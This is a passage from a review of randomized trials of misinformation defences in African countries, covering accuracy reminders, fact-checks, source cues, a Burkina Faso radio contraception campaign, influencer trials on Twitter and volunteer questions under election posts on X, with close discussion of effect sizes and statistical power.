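The reminder and the tips are based on different ideas about why people share falsehoods. A reminder helps people who could have spotted the falsehood but weren't thinking about whether it was true, while tips help people who don't know what to look for. The reason can differ from person to person, so the researchers used the first-stage data to predict which intervention would suit whom.

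The planned rule chose among four interventions and did no better than giving everyone the reminder. A simpler rule, which chose only between the reminder and the tips, cut sharing of false posts by 3.3 percentage points (7%), 1 point more than giving everyone the reminder. This rule would give the tips to 21% of participants, who were on average less digitally literate, slightly older and more likely to be women than the rest. People in that group said they would share 55.5% of false posts after the reminder and 49.0% after the tips.

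This is the most interesting result in the experiment, but it needs repeating. The researchers hadn't registered the simpler rule in advance, and they never used it to assign interventions. Instead, they estimated its effect from people who happened to get the intervention the rule would have chosen. This method is sound because they assigned interventions at random and tested the rule on different people from those they built it on. However, they settled on this version after seeing that variation between people came mainly from false sharing, and it beat the reminder by only one point.

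### Who took part, and whether they were guessing

In the second stage, 27,758 people started talking to the chatbot and 20,174 qualified and agreed to take part, but only 11,567 stayed until they were randomly assigned to a group. Losses before random assignment can't bias the comparison between groups, but they mean that the results apply to people patient enough to stay that long. After assignment, 8.7% dropped out, and the researchers weighted the remaining answers to allow for this. The Kenyan participants were 29 years old on average, seven years younger than the Kenyans in Afrobarometer's national survey, and the Nigerians were 26, six years younger. Both samples were also better educated. Facebook supplied advertising credits for the study, which tested Facebook's own tips and labels. The researchers state that their funders had no role in the study, and the results for the labels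 were not favourable.

Demand effects are a real possibility, because asking people to judge a headline's accuracy strongly hints at what the researchers care about. Offer-Westort and colleagues reply that digitally skilled people should be the best at guessing the study's purpose, yet the interventions had larger effects on the less skilled. That is not a strong argument, because less skilled people also shared more false posts to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

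### Full fact-checks and belief in Nigeria and South Africa

A label gives a verdict in a few words, whereas a fact-check also gives the reasons. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom, two of them in all four countries, for *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021). Africa Check, which took part along with the British charity Full Fact and Argentina's Chequeado, dates the fieldwork to September and October 2020. The topics included COVID-19, climate change and the economy, according to Full Fact's *Fact checking works* (2021). Fact-checkers have an interest in showing that fact-checks work, but Full Fact says that the partners had decided to publish whatever they found.

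Fact-checks reduced false beliefs in all four countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, and the effects varied surprisingly little between them. Pooled across countries, the reduction was at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, or about 15% of the scale's range. Exposure to the misinformation itself raised false beliefs by less than 0.07 points. One viewing in a survey may well understate the effect of a rumour that several relatives forward, so this result doesn't show that misinformation is harmless.

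Porter and Wood contacted participants again and found most of the effects still detectable more than two weeks later. Bowles and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that the effects of fact-checks weaken substantially within a few weeks. Both descriptions can be right, because an effect that fell from 0.59 to 0.25 points, for example, would have lost more than half its size but could still be easy to detect in a large sample. Porter and Wood emphasise that the effects were often durable, so it would be wrong to cite the experiment as showing that they disappear.

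A later experiment, *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023), found smaller effects on a harder subject. It surveyed 10,600 people in June and July 2021, again including Nigerians and South Africans. Each person judged three false claims about vaccines. Two were the same everywhere (that the Gates Foundation would make enormous profits from the vaccines, and that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA) and the third was local. For each claim, the researchers randomly assigned people to see nothing, the misinformation, or the misinformation followed by a published fact-check. People who were shown a video could not skip ahead, so exposure was guaranteed.

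Corrections made beliefs more accurate by 0.16 points on a four-point scale, about 5% of the scale's range, and misinformation made them less accurate by 0.09 points. No correction backfired. The third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines changed their beliefs least, which may partly explain why the average effect is much lower than in 2020. After two weeks, 39% of the gain remained, or about 0.06 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The follow-up did not include Nigeria or South Africa, so of these two experiments, only the 2020 one provides evidence on persistence there.

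The corrections had no detectable effect on vaccine attitudes or on willingness to be vaccinated. The null result for attitudes is strong because the experiment could have detected an effect of 0.055 SD, but the one for willingness is weak because the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.27 SD or more.

Fact-checks changed beliefs in Porter's study, but labels did not change sharing in the Messenger experiment. Offer-Westort and colleagues take their null result as support for the view that believing and sharing are different things. The amount of information also differed. Porter's participants read or watched an explanation and then answered a question about the same claim, which partly tested whether they had understood the explanation. The Messenger participants saw a short warning and decided whether to pass the post on. To find out which difference matters, an experiment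 would need to test labels and full fact-checks on the same posts and measure both belief and sharing.

### Whose name is on the message

Advice on fighting rumours often recommends sending corrections through people the audience trusts. The evidence usually comes from surveys of whom people trust, which don't measure whose messages change their minds. Someone may trust their pastor more than any official and still prefer to hear about vaccines from a nurse. To measure the effect of a source cue, researchers must keep the message the same and randomly assign the name attached to it.

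Few researchers have run such experiments in African countries. The clearest example is from Uganda, where Blair, Curtice and colleagues (2022), in *Public Trust, Policing, and the COVID-19 Pandemic*, interviewed 2,587 people by phone between July and September 2020. These respondents were about three-quarters of a sample drawn for a study of policing in 2018, which had selected 12 people at random from each of 288 villages. The researchers randomly varied who endorsed the government's COVID-19 restrictions. Endorsements from government officials produced more support than those from religious authorities, traditional leaders or international NGOs.

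This result would surprise anyone who assumes local voices always persuade best, particularly in a country where the same president has ruled since 1986 and the police used the pandemic to suppress opposition protests. But the experiment measured support for rules, not belief in a claim. The government had made these rules and the police enforced them, sometimes violently, so hearing an official's name may have reminded people that the rules were law. Nurses and bishops can't make or enforce laws, and the power to do so doesn't make an official's denial of a rumour more convincing.

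Fear could also have affected the answers, since telling a stranger on the phone that you disagree with the government may feel risky. Blair and colleagues ran two list experiments, the technique used to conceal individual answers about lockdown visits in Zimbabwe, and found that people weren't exaggerating their compliance with the restrictions. The experiments didn't test whether people were honest about which messages they supported.

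In the same survey, people who trusted the government more reported complying more, especially if they trusted the Ministry of Health or the police. Trust in local authorities and other citizens was only weakly linked to compliance. These correlations agree with the experiment, though complying may itself make people think better of the authorities. Less trusting people knew, if anything, slightly more about the symptoms of COVID-19, so giving them more facts would probably not have made them more compliant.

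Blair and colleagues cite one more African experiment, from Malawi. It randomly varied several features of a hypothetical situation at once, and people responded more to some authorities than to others. The WhatsApp trials don't show whether the source of a message matters, because Kubatana sent every message in the Zimbabwe trial and a technical failure spoiled the planned test of source cues in South Africa.

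Claims about which sender works best against misinformation in African countries therefore rest on very little evidence. The missing experiment would randomly attribute the same false voice note, and the same correction, to a friend, a health ministry, a church or an NGO. To detect a difference of 0.1 SD between any two senders, it would need about 1,550 people per sender, or 6,200 in all. At the Messenger experiment's rate of 50 cents a person, the airtime would cost about $3,100.

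## Trials that randomize radio stations, influencers and public posts

Researchers can make sure that people look at a message in a survey experiment, but not on village radio or X (formerly Twitter). To learn what happens there, they have randomly chosen which radio stations, social media influencers and public posts receive an intervention. In rural Burkina Faso, women who received a radio in 2017 became less likely to use contraception, unless their local station was running a family-planning campaign. In an experiment with only 125 posts during South Africa's 2024 election, false posts that volunteers questioned got 82% fewer reposts than other false posts. A trial with 302 influencers in Kenya and South Africa finished its fieldwork in mid-2023, but no results appear to be public.

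### Why assign a station instead of a listener

Sending a radio programme to the phones of randomly chosen people, as the Freetown researchers did with audio dramas, leaves out much of what happens on air. Radio listeners switch off, or half-listen while cooking. The programme also replaces whatever the station would otherwise have broadcast, and its effect includes that loss. If half the women in a village heard the programme and told the other half about it, comparing the two halves would understate its effect. Assigning whole broadcast areas by lottery keeps most of those conversations within one group.

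Randomizing whole areas makes estimates less precise, because people in the same area share clinics, markets and harvests and so tend to give similar answers. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of people interviewed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people per area and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between areas. The Burkina Faso trial in the working paper *Mass Media and Contraception Use* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2026) surveyed 7,515 women in 16 areas, or about 470 in each. If only 1% of the variation came from differences between areas, the divisor would be 1 + 469 × 0.01 ≈ 5.7, and the trial would be about as precise as one that assigned 1,320 women individually. By the usual rule (the sample needed is 31 divided by the square of the effect), the smallest effect it could detect would be about 0.15 SD instead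 of 0.06 SD. Interviewing more women would hardly help, since even an unlimited number in 16 areas would be equivalent to at most 16/0.01 = 1,600 assigned individually.

Including more stations in a trial would help, but few countries have many stations with separate audiences. Burkina Faso is unusually suitable because its national stations broadcast mainly in French, which fewer than 20% of rural people speak, while community stations use local languages and have the largest audiences. Even there, the researchers found only 16 stations with large audiences and distinct coverage areas.

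### Two lotteries in Burkina Faso

The researchers paired the 16 stations by how many local women used modern contraception and randomly chose one station from each pair. From June 2016 to December 2018, the eight chosen stations carried a family-planning campaign by Development Media International (DMI), a nonprofit that specialises in health campaigns on radio and television. Each station aired a 90-second spot ten times a day, about 9,000 times in all, and three hour-long phone-in shows a week. The campaign took up 4% of total airtime but 17% of peak listening time, when it mostly replaced debates and call-in shows. The other eight stations kept their usual schedules.

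A separate lottery among households without a radio, in both kinds of area, selected 1,557 women to receive a solar-powered radio worth $13. DMI's staff found 1,130 of them between March and June 2017. Most of the others were away working in distant fields. Interviewers surveyed the women from April to June 2016 and reached 89.5% of them again in November and December 2018. All lived in villages with fewer than 1,500 people, no grid electricity and a health centre within five kilometres, so they rarely saw television and could get contraceptives fairly easily. About 8% of the country's population lives in such villages.

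The table shows effects on the share of women using modern contraception, in percentage points. *The Media or the Message?* (Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen, 2021) is an earlier published version of the analysis, and its figures are still in circulation.

| | 2021 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving a radio, station without the campaign | −5.2 (p = 0.039) | −4.6 (p = 0.042) |
| Receiving a radio, station with the campaign | +5.8 (p = 0.030) | +5.3 (p = 0.026) |
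| Living in a campaign area, all women | +5.9 (p = 0.046) | +5.1 (p = 0.011) |

The two versions choose their control variables differently, which may explain why the figures moved. The conclusions didn't change.

Without the campaign, a new radio lowered contraceptive use by 4.6 points, or 14% (95% confidence interval roughly −9 points to just below zero). These intention-to-treat effects include women who never received their radio and those whose radio had broken. The lottery raised the share of households with a radio from 32% to 66%. If the whole effect came from the additional 34% of households that had a radio, contraceptive use in those households would have fallen by 4.6/0.34, or about 13.5 points. That is a very large effect for roughly one more hour of listening a week, though it is somewhat overstated because some radios worked for a while and then failed. The true effect is probably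 towards the smaller end of the confidence interval.

### Why a radio alone might reduce contraceptive use

The survey doesn't support the obvious guess that women heard false claims about contraception on the radio. Women who received a radio outside the campaign areas were no more likely to believe that contraception causes sterility or to want more children. They were 19 percentage points more likely to have heard about family planning on the radio, but they knew no more about it. Station directors said the ordinary programmes mainly advertised the weeks when clinics gave out free contraceptives, which most women already knew about.

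Glennerster and colleagues suspect social pressure. Debates and call-in shows filled 17% of peak airtime on the ordinary stations, and callers condemned family planning or said that a woman needed her husband's consent. Managers said that hosts felt unprepared to contradict such callers. Men hosted 83% of peak airtime. A woman who listens every evening may conclude that her neighbours disapprove of contraception, and most women in the area were not using it.

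The effect was largest among women who didn't want to become pregnant but weren't using contraception when the trial began. Their use was 8.7 percentage points lower with a radio, meaning that fewer of them started using contraception, during a period when use across the sample rose from 23% to 29.5%. This fits the idea of social pressure, because these women's wishes differed most from what others around them did, but the researchers say it is still a conjecture. Women who received radios also gave slightly more conservative answers about gender (0.086 SD), but that result isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

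If the conjecture is right, this half of the trial is about norms, meaning what people think others do and approve of, and only indirectly about misinformation. It still matters to anyone who hopes wider access to media will drive out rumours, because more listening exposed these women to more official information and more of their neighbours' opinions, and the official information didn't address those opinions. Training hosts to respond to callers would be a cheap remedy, though the trial didn't test that separately.

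### What the campaign changed

The campaign reduced false beliefs about contraception. In campaign areas, 17% of women believed that modern contraception makes women sterile, compared with 26% elsewhere (p = 0.007), and 30% believed it causes sickness, compared with 38% (p = 0.032). Some methods do have side effects, so the fall in the belief about sickness isn't purely a gain in accuracy. An index of knowledge about contraception rose by 0.26 SD. The campaign had no detectable effect on how many children women wanted, their views on gender or their embarrassment about buying contraceptives.

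The campaign mostly affected women who were already inclined to use contraception. Among women using it at the start, 59% were still using it at the end in campaign areas, against 48% elsewhere. Among those who wanted to avoid pregnancy but weren't using anything at the start, 33% were using contraception at the end in campaign areas, against 27% elsewhere. The campaign had no effect on women who had no need for contraception. It also worked better on women who were well informed to begin with, which is slightly discouraging for efforts to reach the most misinformed.

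The persuasion rate allows this effect to be compared with those of other media. It is the share of people who change their behaviour among those who were exposed to the message and weren't already doing what it recommended. In the areas without the campaign, 70.5% of women weren't using contraception, and 89.5% of women in campaign areas often listened to the radio. The persuasion rate is therefore 5.1/(0.705 × 0.895), or about 8%. Glennerster and colleagues cite an estimated persuasion rate of 11.6% for the effect of access to Fox News on the Republican vote in the United States.

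Women in campaign areas had heard thousands of spots recommending contraception, so they may have told surveyors what they thought the surveyors wanted to hear. Clinic and health ministry records support the survey's findings, though less decisively. Clinics in campaign areas held 43 family-planning consultations on average, against 31 elsewhere (p = 0.09), and distributed about twice as many packs of pills (p = 0.007). Health ministry data from 838 health centres show 11% more injectable contraceptives (p = 0.02) and 21% more pills, though the increase in pills could be due to chance.

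They can't check the fall in contraceptive use among women who received radios outside the campaign areas, because those women were scattered among others who used the same clinics. But a demand effect seems unlikely, because the radios came from an organisation that promotes family planning, and a woman who wanted to please it would have exaggerated her use of contraception.

### How much sixteen stations can prove

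The lottery chose one station from each of eight pairs, so it had 2⁸ = 256 possible outcomes. The strictest test of the campaign counts how many of those outcomes would look at least as extreme as the real one if the campaign had no effect. Its two-sided p-value can't go below 2/256, or about 0.008, however large the effect. The paper reports a p-value of 0.000 for knowledge of contraception, which comes from a method that relies on more assumptions.

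With so few areas, a single outside event can also distort the comparison. The 2021 version reports that Marie Stopes International, a family-planning organisation, worked near 68% of the clinics in areas without the campaign, and that the share was 22 points lower in campaign areas. The organisation seems to have directed its services to places where fewer women used contraception, which would make the campaign look less effective than it was. In one northern area, insecurity ended the campaign after six months, and the researchers rightly kept that area in the analysis.

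The radio lottery is less exposed to these problems because it compared hundreds of households within the same areas. It also provides a separate estimate of the campaign's effect, almost 10 points, which is the gap between the effect of a radio with the campaign (+5.3) and without it (−4.6). Women who had no radio at the start and didn't receive one used contraception at the same rate in areas with and without the campaign, so few of the campaign's benefits seem to have passed from listeners to their neighbours.

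One of the three researchers, Joanna Murray, works for DMI. She helped design the study and run the campaign but did not handle or analyse the data.

Radio attracts campaigners because its cost hardly depends on audience size. The pilot cost about $3.1 million, and the researchers put the cost of a national version on 39 stations at $3.4 million. They estimate that each additional woman using contraception cost $39 a year in the pilot and $7 in the national campaign. These estimates depend on the campaign working as well elsewhere as it did in small villages.

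A fact-checking organisation should be careful about applying these numbers to its own work. The trial measured two old beliefs on one subject, but not whether women could judge a new rumour or whether they passed rumours on. The campaign was also far more intense than any fact-checking service. It ran ten spots a day for two and a half years, while South Africans in the WhatsApp trial got about 39 fact-checks over six months.

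Glennerster and colleagues know of only two other randomized trials that tested a health media campaign as people would normally encounter it. One randomized 14 radio stations in an earlier DMI campaign on child survival, also in Burkina Faso. Clinic records showed that more parents sought care for sick children, but households reported no change, and the trial found no effect on child deaths. The other tested celebrity tweets about vaccination in Indonesia. Neither tested fact-checks, so the case for fact-checking on African radio relies on an analogy with health campaigns.

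### Influencers and advertisements on Twitter

Africa Check's podcast had little effect on South Africans who weren't paid to remember it, which leaves open who else could get people's attention. In 2022 and 2023, Africa Check recruited for a trial Twitter users with modest followings, including journalists and activists. Bandiera, Barrutia and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Harnessing social media influencers or using X ads to combat misinformation?*, an analysis plan they wrote before testing any of its hypotheses.

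The researchers ended up with 302 influencers: 40 in a pilot from December 2022 to January 2023, 152 in a first batch from March to May 2023, and 110 in a second from May to June. According to the Social Science Research Council, they had originally planned for 600 in Kenya, South Africa and Bolivia, but suitable people were hard to find. A search for popular accounts that shared reliable news produced 2,041 candidates in Kenya and South Africa, but only about 150 remained after Africa Check vetted them. The researchers then lowered the minimum number of followers, dropped the requirement to have shared reliable news, and advertised for volunteers.

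A lottery picked half of the influencers in each country to post Africa Check's material for eight weeks. Each week they got a short video on how to judge online content and a fact-check of a current claim. One fact-check dealt with a video of a robbery in Guyana that users had described as evidence of rising crime in Nairobi. The suggested wording was sympathetic because the empathetic podcast had produced better results in the South African trial. Influencers got small payments for their time and data whether or not they posted. The other half agreed not to share Africa Check's content.

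A second lottery picked individual followers, regardless of which influencers they followed, to see the same material as paid Twitter advertisements. Together, the two lotteries create four groups, which get the material from an influencer, from advertisements, from both or from neither. The registry entry by Bandiera and colleagues lists about 200,000 followers, split roughly equally among the four groups. Since the researchers spent equal amounts on influencers and advertisements, the trial could show which is the better use of a fact-checker's small budget. It would also come close to the source-cue experiment missing from the survey evidence, but people also see advertisements and posts from accounts they follow at different rates.

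The advertisements went mainly to the roughly 7% of followers who had previously liked or replied to an influencer's posts, because Twitter was also most likely to show them the influencer's posts. Twitter showed the advertisements to 50% of the intended people in the first batch and 75% in the second, or 58% overall. Missing the rest will reduce the advertisements' intention-to-treat effect.

Measuring the influencers' effect requires a more careful comparison. Someone who follows one influencer in the trial has a 50% chance of following one who was posting the material, while someone who follows three has a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. People who follow many journalists are presumably better informed anyway, so a simple comparison would attribute an existing difference to the trial. Bandiera and colleagues will compare followers only with others who follow the same number of influencers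 in the trial. To calculate p-values, they will repeat the random assignment 1,000 times on a computer and see how often chance produces an effect as large as the real one.

### Measuring what followers post

The trial measures what people post, which none of the WhatsApp trials could do. The researchers collected followers' public posts from three months before the eight-week campaign until four weeks after it, so they could test whether any effect faded. About 170,000 followers remained for analysis.

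Nobody can read hundreds of millions of posts, so one machine-learning model decides whether each post makes a verifiable claim, and a second decides whether each verifiable post looks true or false. On test data, the first was right 85% of the time and the second 84%. But false posts may be rare, in which case most of the posts flagged as false will be true. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 verifiable posts are false, and that the second model is right 84% of the time about both true and false posts. It would flag 42 false posts and 152 true ones, 194 in all. If the campaign then stopped ten of the 50 false posts, a cut of 20%, the number of flagged posts would fall by only about eight, or 4%. A null result would therefore be weak evidence that people had not changed what they post.

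The model's training examples of true posts came from established news organisations, and its examples of false posts were ones that Africa Check had debunked, so it may partly be detecting newspaper style rather than accuracy. The researchers will also count links to reliable and unreliable websites, which avoids this problem for posts that contain links.

Two features of the sample could hide an effect. Followers of journalists and activists may already be fairly good at spotting falsehoods. The researchers share this concern, but Africa Check understandably refused to recruit people who spread falsehoods. The researchers also removed the 5% of followers who posted most, because those accounts might be automated. If a small number of real people post a large share of the false content, this will have removed some of them too.

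Data collection also became harder when Twitter started charging researchers in February 2023. The cheapest suitable plan cost $5,000 a month for a million posts. At that rate, 200 million posts would cost $1 million and take more than 16 years, so the team switched to slower methods of collecting posts from the website. The registry entry, last updated in August 2024, lists the trial as ongoing and has no paper attached.

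In a companion study described by the Social Science Research Council, researchers planned to identify users in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Bolivia who repeatedly posted inaccurate health claims, and to tell fact-checkers about a random half of them over six months. They would then see whether fact-checkers checked more of those users' viral posts. This tests whether better information changes what fact-checkers work on, which is assumed in trials on audiences.

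### Questions under election posts in South Africa

During South Africa's 2024 election, volunteers replied to misleading posts on X with short questions, such as "Is this true?" or the Sesotho "Wena o tsebella kae?" (How do you know this?), to get other readers to stop and think. Researchers call these replies social truth queries. Influencers and advertisements distribute finished fact-checks, but these replies need no evidence or verdict, so anyone can post one within minutes, even before a fact-check exists.

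*A collaborative digital field study shows that community-led interventions can minimize engagement*, a preprint, reports a trial on 125 posts that cast doubt on the election. The researchers randomly chose which posts would get questions in replies from volunteers with the South African nonprofit Tales of Turning. The work began a few weeks before the vote on 29 May and continued after it, according to the nonprofit's press release, *Online Community-led Dialogue Reduces Spread of Misinformation by 82%* (2025). Posts assigned to get questions had 77% fewer likes and 82% fewer reposts. The effect was largest when volunteers replied quickly.

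That is by far the largest effect on sharing in any African trial, and it was measured from behaviour on a real platform. The press release's title overstates it, since the 82% applies only to reposts of the questioned posts, not to misinformation in general. When X shows one post less often, another takes its place in people's feeds, and that one might also be false.

Sceptical questions could cause a fall of 82% by persuading a smaller share of readers, because reposts lead to more reposts. Suppose each repost leads on average to 0.9 further reposts. One initial repost grows to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. If a sceptical question lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.5, a cut of 44%, the total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, a cut of 80%. X's ranking system could amplify this further, because how widely it shows a post depends on people's reactions. A post that misses a few likes in the first hour may therefore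 lose most of its audience. This would also explain why speed mattered.

The ranking system could also have had the opposite effect, because a reply is a reaction, and a question that starts an argument might lead X to show the post to more people. The experiment measured the combined effect of readers' decisions and X's ranking system as it worked in mid-2024. The same question might have a different effect on a platform that ranks posts differently, or on X after its ranking system changes. On WhatsApp, which doesn't rank messages this way, only readers' own decisions would matter.

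The timing result has a simpler explanation too. A question can't remove likes a post already has, so an early reply always has more room to make a difference. Unless the trial also randomized how quickly volunteers replied, the posts that got early replies may also have differed from those that got late ones.

### Could a few viral posts explain it?

The small number of posts is the bigger reason for caution. Most posts get very little attention and a few get a great deal, so an average over about 60 posts can depend heavily on one of them. If each group had 62 posts, all with 10 reposts except for one in the comparison group with 1,000, the comparison group would average 26 reposts and the other group 10. That 62% fall would have nothing to do with the questions. Random assignment makes such luck equally likely to favor either group, but it doesn't prevent it in a small experiment. Statistical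 methods that give less weight to extreme values help, though they can't fully make up for having so few posts. The figures of 77% and 82% probably have wide margins of error, and a repeat with several hundred posts would be more useful than any reanalysis of these.

Survey evidence supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The preprint also reports two survey experiments in which 1,607 people saw posts from the field study. Questions under a post made people rate it as less accurate and trust its author less. An earlier survey experiment, *Social Truth Queries as a Novel Method for Combating Misinformation* (Wack and Jalbert, 2024), tested the method on about 4,000 people in the context of Kenya's 2022 election. The questions made false posts seem slightly less accurate but did not change whether people would share them. The field and survey results could both be right if small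 changes in readers' reactions grow as a post spreads, which a survey can't reproduce. But the Kenyan result makes a cut of four-fifths harder to accept.

The field experiment also tested the questions only under posts that the volunteers judged false or misleading. "Is this true?" contains no information about the post, so it might reduce interest in an accurate report of a delayed vote count too. A party that wanted to suppress such a report could post the same question. The researchers could measure discernment fairly easily by randomly assigning the questions to accurate posts as well and comparing how much reposts fell for each kind of post.

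## Which effects repeat across trials and how fast they fade

Explaining why a specific claim is false has reduced belief in it, at least for a while, in every African trial that measured this. No other defence has worked as consistently. Gains in judging unfamiliar stories are small, and some trials found none. Each effect on real behaviour comes from a single trial. How long the effects last is mostly unknown, because only three research teams in the region have published results from two points in time after an intervention ended.

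### The trials side by side

The table gives one main effect per trial. "Points" are percentage points unless the row mentions a scale.

| Country and fieldwork | What researchers randomized | Outcome | Effect | Time from intervention to measurement | Take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso, 2016–18 | Which radio stations ran a family-planning campaign | Women using modern contraception | +5.1 points | None; final weeks of a 30-month campaign | 89.5% often listened to radio |
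| Sierra Leone, 2019 | WhatsApp audio drama that named the myth | Belief that mosquitoes cause typhoid | About −17 points | At most 5½ weeks | 74% got at least two of four episodes |
| Zimbabwe, 2020 | Day on which a WhatsApp message arrived | Answers to factual questions | +0.26 SD | 3 days | Unknown |
| Nigeria and South Africa (with Argentina and the UK), 2020 | Fact-checks in a survey | Belief in the claims they covered | At least −0.59 on a five-point scale | Minutes, then over 2 weeks | Everyone saw them |
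| South Africa, 2020–22 | WhatsApp fact-checks with paid quizzes | Discernment on new stories | +0.06 SD | None; end of six months of messages | 36 points more listened to the podcast than in the control group |
| Kenya and Nigeria, 2021 | Accuracy reminder in a chatbot survey | False posts people would share | −2.3 points | Minutes | Everyone saw it |
| Ten countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, 2021 | Vaccine fact-checks in a survey | Accuracy of beliefs | +0.16 on a four-point scale | Minutes, then 2 weeks (but not in Nigeria or South Africa) | Everyone saw them |
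| Côte d'Ivoire, 2021 | Four-minute literacy video | Stories judged correctly | +0.3 points (±1.6) | 2 to 6 weeks | Watched on an interviewer's tablet |
| Kenya, 2022 | Five-day text-message course | Misinformation people would share | −28% | Same day, then 7 to 11 weeks | Unclear; all were volunteers |
| Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, 2022 | Ten school lessons | Passing a test on health claims | +33 points | End of term, then one year | Whole classes |
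| South Africa, 2024 | Volunteers' questions under posts on X | Reposts | −82% | While the posts circulated | Does not apply |

Ranking the interventions by the size of these effects would be misleading. If test scores are normally distributed, the school course's gain is about 0.85 SD, roughly 14 times the South African gain on new stories. But the school test covered the nine concepts that teachers had just taught, whereas the South African participants judged stories that Africa Check had never mentioned. Take-up also differed, since everyone in the survey experiments saw the intervention, while a quarter of the people assigned the Freetown drama got fewer than two episodes.

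### Repeating a trial and repeating an idea

An exact replication runs the same intervention again on new people, while a conceptual replication tests the same idea with new materials. If an exact replication fails, the first result was probably luck or depended on the people involved. A failed conceptual replication is weaker evidence against the original because the new materials may have caused the failure.

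The school course has the best exact replication in the region. Researchers tested it in separate trials in three countries, and it raised pass rates in each. Porter and Wood did something similar on a small scale in 2020, running two of their 22 fact-checks in all four countries. In the Messenger experiment, the accuracy reminder did well in the first stage and then reduced false sharing among new people in the second. A single team did all the runs in each case, and no independent team appears to have repeated an African trial exactly.

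Facebook's tips for spotting false news come closest to an independent replication, because three teams tested versions of them. *How Effective Are Media Literacy Interventions at Countering Misinformation* (2024), the Democratic Erosion consortium's review of nine interventions, covers all three. Guess and colleagues (2020) gave six tips to people in the United States and India. Discernment improved at first among 1,369 Hindi speakers online, but the gain didn't appear in a later survey, and discernment didn't improve at all among 2,695 Indians interviewed in person. Arechar and colleagues (2023) gave four tips to people in 16 countries and found gains in some richer countries but none in the poorer ones, including Nigeria and South Africa. In Kenya and Nigeria, ten tips cut the sharing of false posts by 2.0 points, just short of statistical significance. The tips may help some people briefly,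 but these results give little reason to expect much from them in African countries.

The accuracy reminder has a better record across the same 16 countries. However, *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) notes that reminders are meant to work in the moment and don't teach anything.

Outside Africa, researchers have repeatedly tested a short video about emotional manipulation. In laboratory studies, it reliably makes people better at recognising emotive content, according to *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*. *How to "inoculate" against multimodal misinformation*, a conceptual replication with about 380 people, found an effect of 0.95 SD on how reliable people thought misinformation was. That is about 16 times the gain in discernment from six months of WhatsApp messages in South Africa, which illustrates how much results from a captive audience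 can differ from those in the field.

### Which findings have repeated

Correcting a named claim has worked repeatedly, including for fake COVID-19 cures in Zimbabwe, typhoid in Freetown, vaccines and economic claims in surveys, and the belief that contraceptives cause sterility in Burkina Faso. The sources of the corrections included a human rights group, actors, professional fact-checkers and radio stations. These are mostly conceptual replications, and their variety makes it unlikely that the result depends on one organisation or format. The size of the effect is much less certain. Fact-checks moved beliefs by about 15% of the scale in the 2020 surveys but by only 5% in the 2021 vaccine surveys.

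The evidence on whether training helps people judge new claims is mixed. The South African gain was small and statistically fragile, and the Ivorian video had no detectable effect. Democratic Erosion reports that all three Kenyan courses improved discernment as well as reducing intentions to share misinformation, which makes general suspicion a less likely explanation of the 28% cut. It also lists an eight-week course that improved discernment among 470 undergraduates at one Nigerian university, but researchers tested them only right after it ended. Lessons seem to carry over when they teach a specific trick and the new claims use that trick. The title of *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests a similar split in research on chatbots.

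*Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) tests whether people who watched a correction can answer a differently worded question about the same claim. This is a useful intermediate test between asking about a named claim and asking about a new one, because someone who had only memorised a sentence would fail it. None of the African trials included such a test, so some of their gains on named claims could come from remembering a phrase. This is probably least true of the Freetown questions, because participants answered them weeks after hearing a story rather than a slogan.

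Results on sharing intentions are also mixed, though most point towards less sharing. The Kenyan courses cut sharing intentions by 28% and the accuracy reminder cut them by 4.9%, while the Ivorian video and the warning labels had no detectable effect. The South African fact-checks didn't reduce self-reported sharing on average. Sharing matters even when the sharer doesn't believe the story, which is partly why Offer-Westort and colleagues chose it as their main outcome. They give the example of Iran, where dozens of people died after drinking methanol, supposedly because of a rumour that alcohol prevents COVID-19. Athey planned to ask about half of the participants in the Kenyan trial, chosen at random, how accurate each post was before asking whether they would share it, to see whether a course still helps people who get a reminder anyway.

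Only one African study really addresses verification habits. After six months of fact-checks, South Africans knew more about how to check a story but didn't report checking more often. A large unreported improvement is unlikely, because people usually exaggerate good habits. The school trials offer related evidence, since students who took the course were better at assessing health claims they had met in daily life, but researchers had asked them to assess those claims.

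Each team measured a different behaviour, so each behavioural result rests on a single study. The Burkina Faso campaign has the best evidence because clinic records support what women told interviewers. In Zimbabwe, the margin of error for the drop in lockdown visits is almost as large as the drop itself, and the fall in reposts on X is based on 125 posts. The 2021 fact-checks didn't detectably change willingness to be vaccinated, although the text version of the South African fact-checks seemed to raise it a little.

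### The same defences outside Africa

Experts are more hopeful about literacy training than the evidence justifies. In April 2023, Democratic Erosion's researchers asked 138 policymakers, practitioners and academics how they would divide funding among 12 kinds of defence. Specialists in the Global South gave literacy training the most. By then, researchers had run 16 randomized trials of literacy training worldwide and 56 of debunking.

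The review covers nine literacy interventions in 14 low- and middle-income countries. Four had positive effects, two had none and three had mixed results. The four positive results are weaker than they sound. They include the Nigerian undergraduate course and the ten tips in the Messenger experiment, whose effect on false posts narrowly missed significance. That leaves the Kenyan text-message courses and the Indian online tips, whose effect didn't last.

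Before India's 2019 election, Badrinathan (2021) sent trainers to people's homes in the city of Gaya for an hour each. Participants learned how to verify information, practised by fact-checking four false stories, and got tips on limiting the spread of misinformation. Two weeks later, they were on average no better at telling true stories from false ones than people who hadn't been trained. But supporters of parties other than the ruling BJP became better at spotting false stories, while BJP supporters became worse, especially with stories that favoured their party. This is much clearer evidence than the Ivorian trial's that loyalty can block a lesson.

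With 1,224 participants, though, the Gaya trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or more, so it can't rule out a gain as small as the 0.06 SD found in South Africa. But a gain that small would hardly justify the cost of an hour of one-to-one teaching.

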